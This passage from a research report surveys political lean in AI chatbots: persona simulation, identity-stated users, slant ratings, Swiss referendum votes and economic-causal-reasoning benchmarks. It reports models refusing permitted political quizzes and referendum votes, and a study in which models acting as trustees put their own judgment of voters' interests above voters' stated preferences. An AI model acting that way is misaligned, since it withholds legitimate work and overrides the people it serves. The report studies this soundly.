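| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the stories moved answers further from those of real people. This is clearly true of authority and purity, on which real conservatives score higher than real liberals. The stories widened the gap between conservative and liberal personas on both. On authority, that gap was 0.7 points larger than the real one without the stories and 1.9 points larger with them. On harm and fairness, though, the stories brought conservative personas closer to real conservatives' scores.

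The benchmark may explain some of the drift. The real respondents were volunteers in a study published in 2009, with a median age of 32, and an older shopkeeper in rural Iowa might respect authority more than they did. One of the "liberal" personas ran a technology company in Singapore, which makes her an odd choice to represent American liberals. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found a similar problem with personas based on people's public behaviour. When the behaviour came from an unrelated setting, these personas rarely did better than basic demographic ones, mainly because they described the wrong population.

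The questionnaire measures moral attitudes, which differ from views on tariffs. Still, its results suggest that a detailed story doesn't necessarily make a persona more individual. If every detail is typical of conservatives, the details just repeatedly indicate that the persona is conservative.

### When the trait belongs to the user

People also tell chatbots about themselves, which may change the answers without any role-play. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested this during the 2024 presidential campaign in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*. They put 573 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November. Each question had 22 versions, some beginning with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They collected more than 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

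Cen and colleagues compared free-text answers using a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured the distance between lists, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. Answers to users with different stated identities were about 0.08 apart on average. Of the six models they compared in detail, Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most and GPT-4's generally changed least. GPT-4o's answers changed a lot when users stated their party and least when they said "I am White", while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed almost the opposite pattern.

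Some of these differences were noise, because the models' answers varied from day to day even with the randomness setting at zero. Answers about election procedures also differed by identity, though they shouldn't depend on who is asking. Answers about the candidates generally differed more, so identity probably had some real effect.

The answers often differed in emphasis. Asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discussed similar topics with both parties' supporters, but it told a Republican more about Republican priorities such as lower costs and less government involvement. The distance measure shows how much an answer changed but not whether it moved left or right, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would be more favourable to unions when talking to a Black or poorer user. Even if it would, that wouldn't mean it role-plays such people inaccurately.

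### Union approval by race, sex and income

None of these tests asked about unions, but unions would be a good subject for one. In Gallup's figures, the real differences by race, sex and income are all under 10 points, compared with 37 between the parties. A model that stereotypes people by race, sex or income could greatly exaggerate those small differences.

The poll could detect only large errors, however. The margin of error on the difference between two halves of its sample, such as women and men, is about 8 points, which is larger than the 6-point difference between the real respondents. If simulated women were 12 points more favourable than simulated men, that could be correct, but a 30-point difference couldn't be.

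The difference in approval between college graduates and people with a high school education or less shrinks from 9 points to about 3 (78% and 75%) when people with no opinion are left out. A model that never answers "don't know" and shows a 9-point difference would therefore exaggerate the effect of education, even though it would appear to match the published table.

The direction of income's effect on a persona's answers could reveal a stereotype. A model that associates unions with low-paid workers might make its poorest personas the most favourable to unions, although real approval is lowest in the poorest households.

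The most informative test would prompt the model with the same personas, with and without a stated party affiliation. If the model uses race mainly as a clue to party, the difference between its white and non-white personas should shrink when the prompt states the party. If the difference stays the same or grows, the model is probably counting race twice.

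## The positions models take when given no persona

Without a persona, most chatbots lean liberal on American political questions. The lean is strongest when researchers make a model choose between two answers and weaker when it writes freely. It nearly disappears in some tests that use real laws. Some of this evidence covers unions and a little covers tariffs, but almost none covers corporate statements.

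### One-word answers compared with voters

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study to about 40 models. The questions covered subjects such as abortion, healthcare, policing, immigration and government spending. Each model had to pretend to be "a U.S. voter", with no party or other trait stated, and answer with a single word such as "support" or "oppose".

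The researchers used *principal components analysis* to place the models and the survey's 60,000 respondents on a left–right scale. This method finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the most variation between people, in this case 32%. Strong Democrats averaged −3 on the scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo and Gemma 27B were among those well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The least liberal models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

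Aldahoul and colleagues also asked the questions without telling the models to pretend to be voters, because even that minimal instruction is a role. The two sets of answers agreed at about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For a model that splits its answers evenly between "support" and "oppose", that means about 15% of them changed. The lean therefore doesn't seem to come from the role. But several models refused to take positions when told to answer "as an LLM", and refusals can remove some of the most cautious models from such comparisons. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes that other chatbots completed.

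Part of the lean could come from models always giving the majority's answer. A model that gave the typical American's view in one word would always approve of unions and disapprove of Trump's tariff increases, as most Americans do, and both answers count as liberal. It would give the conservative answer on corporate statements, which just under half of Americans support. If most voters take the liberal side on most of the survey's questions, a model with no leaning of its own could look like a strong Democrat. But majority answers can't easily explain the results without the voter role, because that prompt doesn't ask what a typical voter thinks.

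The lean also varies by issue. Aldahoul and colleagues rescaled each issue so that the average strong Democrat scored 0 and the average strong Republican 1, which put the median voter at about 0.30. Roughly half the models' positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On taxes, gun control and immigration, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

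To measure inconsistency, the researchers counted each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and calculated the variance:

variance = 1 − (share of liberal answers − share of conservative answers)²

This is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they are evenly split.

| | Variance | Implied split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.60 | 82% to 18% |
| Average strong partisan | 0.61 | 81% to 19% |
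| Median voter | 0.79 | 73% to 27% |

The models were about as consistent as strong partisans and more consistent than ordinary voters. The paper's abstract instead compares them to moderate voters whose strong opinions on different subjects cancel out. That description fits Mistral Large better than GPT-4o, which was close to strong Democrats on nearly every issue.

### Essays and conversations

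People ask chatbots to write something more often than they ask for a one-word political opinion. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues collected 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and replaced their subjects with 212 political issues. Eight models from November 2024 answered a sample of these prompts. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, classified every answer on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable.

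On more than 70% of the issues, each model took one position in at least half of its answers. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and its usual position was neutral on 69 of these and favourable or unfavourable on 111. Many of those 111 positions aren't partisan, since the list includes domestic violence and white supremacy. On 20 issues with comparable polling, though, all eight models' positions were much closer to those of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. The models also took similar positions to one another on most issues, so switching between them would rarely have given a user a different slant. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and all are now two years old.

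Aldahoul and colleagues tested newer models on questions from real users. They took the users' questions from 1,019 political conversations with ChatGPT, gave them to five other models, and used three more models to judge whether each answer was liberal, neutral or conservative. The table covers the 883 conversations that all three judges rated.

| Model | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
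| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 13% | 81% | 7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 80% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 79% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 66% | 13% |

Most answers were neutral, but in all six rows liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones. Criminal justice, inequality and the environment drew especially liberal answers. The judges agreed with one another only moderately (0.38 on the same chance-corrected scale), so the exact percentages are uncertain. The sample of questions is also rather odd, with sixty-six about alternate histories involving the Nazis. Grok's answers to these account for a good part of its conservative total.

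The models' lean in ordinary conversation may be too weak to change many people's minds. In an experiment by the same team, 1,523 Americans discussed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with a chatbot for three minutes each. For each subject, the researchers chose the models with the most liberal or most conservative survey answers. When these models behaved normally, they had no detectable effect on opinions (−0.2 points). Instructing a model to argue for one side made the effect about 10.6 points larger.

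### How Americans rate the answers

Another way to detect a lean is to show people the answers and ask whether they look slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, did this with 24 models and 30 questions. They collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

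Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did in those of seven. Republicans might see any answer that isn't conservative as slanted, but that wouldn't explain why Democrats saw the slant too. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

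Hall acknowledges that people may consider a correct answer slanted or an incorrect one neutral. People rated written answers, so forced-choice questions can't be the only cause of the lean. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, so they could write more balanced answers than they did by default.

Stray and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they approved of an answer, not whether it looked slanted. They first asked for each participant's own position on the issue so that they could compare the two sides directly. The questions to the chatbots came from Reddit and ranged from neutral to angry. Models answered in about 150 words, and participants didn't know which model had written an answer. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

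| Model | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

These differences are fairly small. When the researchers told GPT to argue for the liberal side, the gap was 0.28, more than twice as large as in its default answers. Grok came close to equality mainly because liberals liked its answers much less than GPT's, while conservatives liked them no more than GPT's.

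### Unions, the minimum wage and taxes on the wealthy

Three of the 20 issues in that study concern economic fairness. Participants said whether they approved of labour unions, supported a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour, and favoured higher taxes on wealthy Americans. The study has no questions on tariffs or corporate statements, though its question on diversity efforts at work is close to a subject companies often make statements about.

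Stray and colleagues single out taxes on the wealthy, on which Grok's answers pleased the conservative side more, but its answers on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to every adult, pleased the liberal side more. On unions, answers of all kinds tended to get relatively high approval. On the minimum wage, one participant praised Gemini's default answer for pointing out that a higher minimum "can hurt people as well", so at least some default answers included the conservative case.

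Results for a single model on a single issue are imprecise. Each model's answers on an issue got about 186 ratings, or roughly 90 from each side if the sides were equal in size. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, chance could produce a difference of about 0.09 between the sides. That is larger than the average differences for Claude and Gemini, so some of the apparent variation between issues could be noise. The broader pattern is probably real, because on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech most of the models' default answers pleased conservatives more.

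Opinion on unions also fitted the main liberal–conservative divide poorly. Stray and colleagues applied principal components analysis to participants' own positions on the 20 issues. As expected, the scale that explained the most variation ran from liberals to conservatives. But opinion on unions, like opinion on the death penalty, was closer to perpendicular than parallel to this scale. If it were exactly perpendicular, someone's place on the scale would not help predict whether they approved of unions.

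This looks hard to reconcile with the 37-point party gap in Gallup's August 2026 poll, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between party and union approval. One reason for the mismatch is that the liberal–conservative scale combines many issues and isn't the same as party. A Republican who is conservative on abortion and immigration may well approve of unions. The data are also thin, because each participant gave a position on only four of the 20 issues, so only about 235 people answered any particular pair. Liberal positions on different issues did tend to go together, so opinion on unions is better described as weakly related to the main scale than as unrelated to it.

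A model's average lean across many issues is a poor guide to its default position on unions, so a researcher has to ask about unions directly. A model could favour liberal positions on climate and abortion and still give balanced answers about unions.

### The Washington Post test

The best-known recent test is Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), done for the *Washington Post*. Schaul had six models answer each question from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study in no more than 30 words, and checked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

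OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It favoured higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, in which the government covers everyone. DeepSeek's model was almost as one-sided. Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

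The word limit exaggerated these differences. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and then removed parts of the set-up. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*'s result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
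| No writing instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No writing instructions, and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Few Republicans support that, so a model that opposes it isn't showing a liberal lean.

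The union question has the same problem. According to the reply, the test treated banning unions as the right-leaning position, but most voters in both parties oppose a ban. Criticism of tariffs should not count as left-leaning, according to the reply, because there is plenty of evidence that tariffs do harm. That objection is weaker as far as party is concerned, because most Republicans approved of Trump's tariff increases and very few Democrats did.

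Longer answers still leaned left, though less obviously. In the reply, two newer models checked answers to the remaining questions for any preference between the sides. At least some preference for the left appeared in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's, but only about 11% of GPT-5.5's were solidly left-wing. Counting one-sided answers therefore misses a common kind of lean, in which a chatbot presents both sides and then favours one.

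AI companies' own tests have given more flattering results. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI found GPT-5 close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Anthropic gives models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether the models treat both sides equally. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5. But a model could write equally good essays for and against unions on request and still favour unions when asked for its own view. Hall, a paid adviser to Meta, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that the companies used their own models as judges, and that models' judgements often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

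### Votes on real laws

The best evidence against a general liberal lean comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national laws several times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Barmettler compared models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums.

Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament on Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. One question is whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. All the models were in a narrow area left of centre. They tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, much as American tests would predict.

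For the referendums, nine leading models were asked to read the summary from the government's official booklet and vote yes or no. Gemini refused 98% of the time, which left eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

| | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between how right-wing a party is and how often models agreed with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
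| Agreement with the Social Democrats compared with the Centre party | 4 points higher | 22 points lower |

The correlation rose for all eight models, and five of them agreed most with the Centre party. Models that were further left on the questionnaire weren't more left-wing in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

Unlike the other models, Grok and Mistral voted no on most of the 48 proposals, Grok on 45 and Mistral on 40. They rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have been averse to change or prone to say "no". Mistral's votes also varied with the language of the question. It voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of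 the proposals.

Some of the centrism may have come from models remembering the referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the real result in 47 of the 48 referendums. Centrist parties are often on the winning side, so a model that remembered the results could easily look centrist, although Barmettler argues that remembering them wouldn't determine which party a model agreed with. Barmettler also compared referendums held before and after models' release dates and found no significant fall in accuracy. That is some evidence against memory, but the paper gives these figures for only two models, with eight later referendums each.

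The lean was also weaker in American tests that used real legislation. Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from Congress, and the models' positions covered almost the whole range between the two parties. Some models also changed places. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most liberal on the voter survey and one of the most conservative on the congressional votes, while the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. In 1,749 Supreme Court cases, most models agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees, partly because many decisions were unanimous.

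Barmettler favours the explanation that models' answers support progressive principles but become more cautious when a proposal has costs. Another possible explanation is that the models often failed to identify the liberal side. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text. A model with a liberal lean would then vote almost at random on such questions and look moderate. The tests so far don't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could try to do so by stating which party supports each bill, though that might make a model vote by party label.

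### How stable the lean is

The direction of the lean is much more stable than its size. In Aldahoul and colleagues' survey test, every model was on the Democratic side, and in the Swiss questionnaire neither a model's country of origin nor its openness predicted its position. But the results for a particular company's models can reverse between tests. In a test by the company Forum AI, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Hall and colleagues found in late summer 2025 that Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models.

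| Test | OpenAI | Google | xAI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant, first round, 2025 | Most left-leaning | Close to neutral | Second most left-leaning |
| Approval by each side (Stray and colleagues) | Liberal side higher by 0.12 | Liberal side higher by 0.07 | Nearly equal |
| 30-word answers (Schaul) | 80% left only | Over 90% both sides | Left only more often than right only |
| News questions (The Star) | Biased answers leaned left | Biased answers leaned left | Biased answers mostly leaned right |
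| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | 98% matched the result | Refused | 94% "no" |

These tests used different versions of the models, and Grok in particular may have changed between tests. But updates can't explain all of the differences, because the order of the models changed even between two tests in the same study by Aldahoul and colleagues. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also found that models' positions on political questionnaires didn't significantly predict the mistakes they made when classifying politically biased text.

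The questionnaire results are probably more relevant to polling questions. "Do you approve or disapprove of labor unions?" and the question on whether businesses should take public stances are both short and general, and neither refers to a specific bill. A model that has to choose would therefore probably answer that it approves of unions. Its answer on corporate statements is harder to predict, since researchers haven't tested it and the public is almost evenly split. On tariffs, a model's answer may depend less on its political leaning than on how it predicts tariffs will affect prices and jobs.

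## How models judge the effects of economic policies

Evidence can show that a claim about a policy's effects, such as "tariffs raise prices", is wrong, but it can't refute an opinion such as "I approve of tariffs", because two people can agree about every effect of a tariff and still disagree about whether it is worth having. Researchers can therefore score a chatbot's claims about effects against published findings, and look for political bias without using a poll as the benchmark.

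Voters can agree about a policy's effects and still disagree about whether they want it. YouGov (2026) found in January that majorities of both parties thought Trump's tariffs had raised the prices they paid. Yet the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Trade War Keeps Cost-Conscious Americans on the Edge of Their Seats* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 58% of Republicans and only 5% of Democrats wanted higher tariffs even if prices increased. The parties also disagree about some effects. In the same survey, 56% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats thought American workers come out ahead when the US charges tariffs.

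There is good evidence for scoring chatbots' answers about how tariffs affect prices. Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues (2020), in *The Return to Protectionism*, found that foreign suppliers didn't cut their prices when the US raised tariffs in 2018, so American buyers paid the whole tariff, an extra cost of $51 billion. An answer that foreigners paid most of these tariffs is factually wrong, whether it supports or opposes tariffs.

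### Testing models on published findings

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on findings like this one. Its questions came from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 5,006 working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed causes, outcomes and the direction of each effect. The researchers kept the cause-and-outcome pairs that turned up at least twice, dropped purely theoretical papers, and had three other models grade the rest. This produced 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Economics professors checked a sample and approved 87% of the findings that had passed the grading, so perhaps one in eight has some flaw.

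Each question describes a setting, a cause and an outcome. One setting is a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. The model has to classify the cause's effect on the outcome as an increase, a decrease, no statistically significant effect or mixed effects.

To pick out the politically contested findings, the researchers asked four models what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect the result to be. On the minimum wage, for example, the market supporter expects employers to hire fewer people, while the intervention supporter expects employment not to fall. The models didn't see the results, but they did see the papers' titles, which may sometimes have hinted at them. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the intervention supporter's expectation in 507 of these and the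 market supporter's in 371.

The table shows how often some of the 20 models were right about each group.

| Model | Result matched the intervention side | Result matched the market side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 67.1% | 53.4% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
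| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |
| **Average of all 20** | 70.3% | 59.8% | +10.5 |

Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the result matched the pro-intervention view. The other three, the two larger Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash, had accuracy gaps small enough to be due to chance. The most recent models tended to have smaller gaps, though GPT-5.2 is an exception.

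To check whether the market-side questions were harder, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every question, then compared 352 questions from each side, matched by rating and subject. The average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and it remained after several changes to the prompt.

### Is the gap a political leaning?

The gap looks less political in error counts than in error rates. The average model got about 151 of the 507 intervention-side questions wrong (29.7%) and about 149 of the 371 market-side questions wrong (40.2%). If every wrong answer had matched the other side's expectation, the errors would almost have cancelled out. Among the models' answers that matched either side, 59.5% matched the intervention side, compared with 57.7% of the published results.

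A forecaster with no political bias could produce the same pattern. If published results match the intervention side more often, a forecaster who is unsure has reason to guess that side, and will then make more errors on questions where the market side is right. Models could have learned to favor the intervention side in this way from the economics research in their training text.

There is some sign of a tilt beyond that. Wrong answers could also be "no effect" or "mixed", so Lee and colleagues counted only the errors that matched one side's expectations:

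error direction = (errors towards intervention − errors towards the market) ÷ all errors

The tilt was positive for 15 of the 20 models. It averaged about 2% for models with private parameters and 7% for open ones, which is much smaller than the accuracy gap suggests.

### Trade and labour

Trade had the smallest accuracy gap of the seven subjects in the study, at 1.0 point in favour of the intervention side. Healthcare had the largest, at 20.2 points, followed by welfare and redistribution at 14.7. But only 38 of the findings were about trade. Assuming an even split between the sides, the gap would move by 5 points if every model got one more question wrong. The category also covers international trade in general, not only tariffs. The result is therefore weak evidence that models judge tariffs fairly.

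Labour had 218 findings and a gap that Lee and colleagues call moderate. They give no separate result for unions or the minimum wage.

Models may get questions about the minimum wage wrong for a different reason, because they rarely predict that a policy will have no effect, and economists often argue about whether a higher minimum wage affects employment at all. *EconCausal* tested 19 models, which were right about 78% of increases and 64% of decreases, but only 19% of the cases in which a study found no significant effect. A model that wrongly predicts job losses in such a case would seem to favour the market side, even if it has no such leaning.

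### Who decides which answer is true?

A critic could object that the "true" answers depend on which studies the researchers chose. Economists decide which questions to study, and journals decide which results to publish. Economists also lean left. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) reports that 47% of the American economists surveyed described themselves as liberal or very liberal and 11% as conservative or very conservative. For that reason alone, a model that learned from their published work could be more accurate when the "true" answer favors intervention.

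Lee and colleagues reply that they chose leading journals because studies there have survived unusually strict review, and that each answer applies to one specific setting. They accept that good individual studies don't make a representative collection. When they adjusted for whether each published effect was an increase, a decrease, mixed or absent, the intervention side's advantage shrank by about 11% but remained statistically significant.

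This is a good defence of the individual answers, since a finding about one minimum-wage rise can be correct even if journals publish too many like it. It supports the comparison between the two sides less well, because adjusting for the direction of an effect doesn't correct for a preference among economists or editors for one side's results. Giving economists the contested questions would help explain the gap. If they showed the same gap, it would probably come from the research literature rather than from something peculiar to chatbots.

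### What models value when the effects are known

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) told the model what effects each policy would have, so that its answers depended on its priorities. The study used a *conjoint experiment*, in which a respondent rates many versions of the same option while several of its features vary at once. The ratings show how much each feature matters to the respondent.

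In one of five scenarios, Chupilkin asked GPT-4o mini to play the trade minister of "Country X" and rate a plan to lower tariffs and other trade barriers on a scale from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). The other scenarios covered fiscal stimulus, interest rates, taxes and regulation. Each prompt gave either a higher or a lower forecast for each of seven outcomes. That makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations per policy, or 640 in all, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times.

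The weights below are the number of points by which the higher version of a forecast changed the rating.

| Forecast | All five policies | Trade liberalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 | −13.7 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 | −13.7 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 | −14.6 |
| Greater risk to banks | −12.7 | −10.0 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 | −7.8 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 | −5.1 |
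| Higher growth | +2.9 | +4.4 |

Because every combination appeared equally often, each weight is the difference between two average ratings. The model rated policies 69 on average when unemployment was low and 53 when it was high.

Chupilkin concludes that the model leans left, because its judgments depended more on jobs, inequality and the environment than on growth, debt and inflation. Four other models, tested only on fiscal stimulus, also responded most to unemployment, and growth had little effect on any of them.

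The low weight on growth is partly a result of the study's design. The two growth forecasts were only 1.5 percentage points apart and both were improvements, so the model never rated a policy that slowed growth, whereas the inequality forecasts ranged from a 2-point fall to a 2-point rise in the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. A change of one percentage point in growth moved the rating by about 2.0 points, and the same change in inflation moved it by about 2.4, so the two had almost equal weight per percentage point. The study also had no human comparison group, and many conservative voters might also reject a policy that raises unemployment.

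These priorities don't imply a fixed position on tariffs. Suppose the forecasts for freer trade are high growth and low inflation, but also high unemployment and inequality. With the weights for trade, this plan would score about 19 points lower than one with the opposite four forecasts. A model with left-leaning priorities could thus favour tariffs if told in the prompt that free trade destroys jobs, an argument many supporters of Trump's tariffs also make.

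### A voter's wishes and a voter's interests

When a chatbot advises someone or votes on their behalf, its judgment of a policy's effects can override that person's opinion. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Delegates to Trustees*, using 100 invented Americans whose biographies GPT-4o wrote. As a *delegate*, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a *trustee*, it scored how well off the person would be over time if the policy passed and if it failed, and the researchers counted a vote for the option with the higher total. For example, GPT-4o predicted that a Republican called Margaret would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65, but scored her long-term interests at 90 with the pension and 40 without it.

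In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of delegate votes for the position, and the second is the share of trustee votes when long-term interests counted most.

| Position | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against raising tariffs on most imports | 63% → 99% | 57% → 91% | 60% → 56% | 64% → 3% |
| For keeping tariffs low | 85% → 98% | 80% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 81% → 100% |
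| For raising the minimum wage | 64% → 72% | 67% → 98% | 65% → 95% | 68% → 99% |
| Against freezing or cutting the minimum wage | 65% → 82% | 84% → 90% | 68% → 89% | 85% → 39% |

Both Claude models moved strongly against tariffs when they considered people's long-term interests. The GPT models gave contradictory answers. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini cast 97% of its votes for raising tariffs and 100% for keeping them low. Each proposal came with its own justification ("to protect domestic industries" or "to promote free trade"), and the model apparently accepted both. Its answers on the minimum wage had the same problem, so they probably reflect a habit of favouring whatever was proposed more than a view about economics.

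Fulay and colleagues classed low tariffs as a position that experts largely share and the minimum wage as one of ten contested issues. Across the contested issues, the votes the model cast on behalf of Republicans matched its default answer 19% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 62% when it acted as a trustee. For Democrats, the match fell only from 92% to 86%. A chatbot told to serve a Republican's interests, as a trustee does, may therefore give advice close to its default position, which was liberal on most of these issues.

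The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether the delegate votes were accurate or whether real people would accept the trustee's judgement. GPT-4o's delegate votes on trade are suspicious because it had all 36 Republicans vote to keep tariffs low, which fits the party's older position better than its current one.

### Why opposing tariffs isn't a sign of a left leaning

In the survey by Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 95% of economists agreed, fully or with provisos, that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare. The share has been 94% or 95% in every round since 1990. According to the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025), experts at a conference in October 2025 agreed that tariffs would damage the American economy and argued mainly about how much.

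Republicans used to cite the same economists. The conservative Heritage Foundation argued for listening to them in *Politicians Should Listen to Economists on Free Trade* (2013) and again, just after Trump's first election, in *Protectionism or Trade Freedom* (2016). Democrats have not always opposed tariffs in office either. Axios' *Economists strike back at the new political consensus on trade* (2024) reports that the Biden administration kept Trump's earlier tariffs and extended some of them.

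A chatbot that calls tariffs bad policy therefore agrees with most economists, nearly all of today's Democrats and the free-market conservatives of 2013. It could have learned the answer from any of them, so the answer alone can't show that the chatbot leans left.

The same problem affects other subjects, because economists often agree with liberals. In the survey, 97% of economists agreed that immigration generally benefits the US economy, and 88% agreed that universal health insurance would increase economic welfare. A model that followed economists would look liberal on both. Agreement among economists doesn't make an opinion a fact, though, and 86% of them also thought incomes in the US should be more equal, which is a value judgement.

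The minimum wage is a better test in one respect, because economists' views on it don't match one party's as closely. The share of economists who agreed that minimum wages increase unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell from 82% in 1990 to 65% in the latest survey. But because experts are so divided, it is harder to say that either answer is wrong.

Even the statement about tariffs and "general economic welfare" involves a judgement about whose gains and losses matter. When the Clark Center polled leading economists on free trade, several added that some people lose from it, and Joseph Altonji of Yale wrote that gains and losses "are not spread evenly". Someone could agree completely with these economists about the effects of a steel tariff and still support the tariff for the sake of steelworkers.

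Researchers could learn more by asking models for numbers, such as how much a given tariff would raise prices. A left-leaning model might exaggerate the harm from Trump's tariffs, but so might a model with old information, since the Clark Center reports that prices had risen slightly less by October 2025 than many economists forecast that spring. To separate these causes, researchers could describe the same tariff once as Trump's and once as Biden's, then compare the predicted price rises. Any consistent difference would be a partisan error, because the importer pays the same duty under either president.

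## Where the default leaning comes from and what a persona or a known user changes

A chatbot's liberal leaning could come from its pretraining text, from the later training that turns it into an assistant, or from its developer's rules on political answers. The later training seems to matter most, although the pretraining text also leans left. It is less clear whether the leaning persists when a chatbot plays a Republican.

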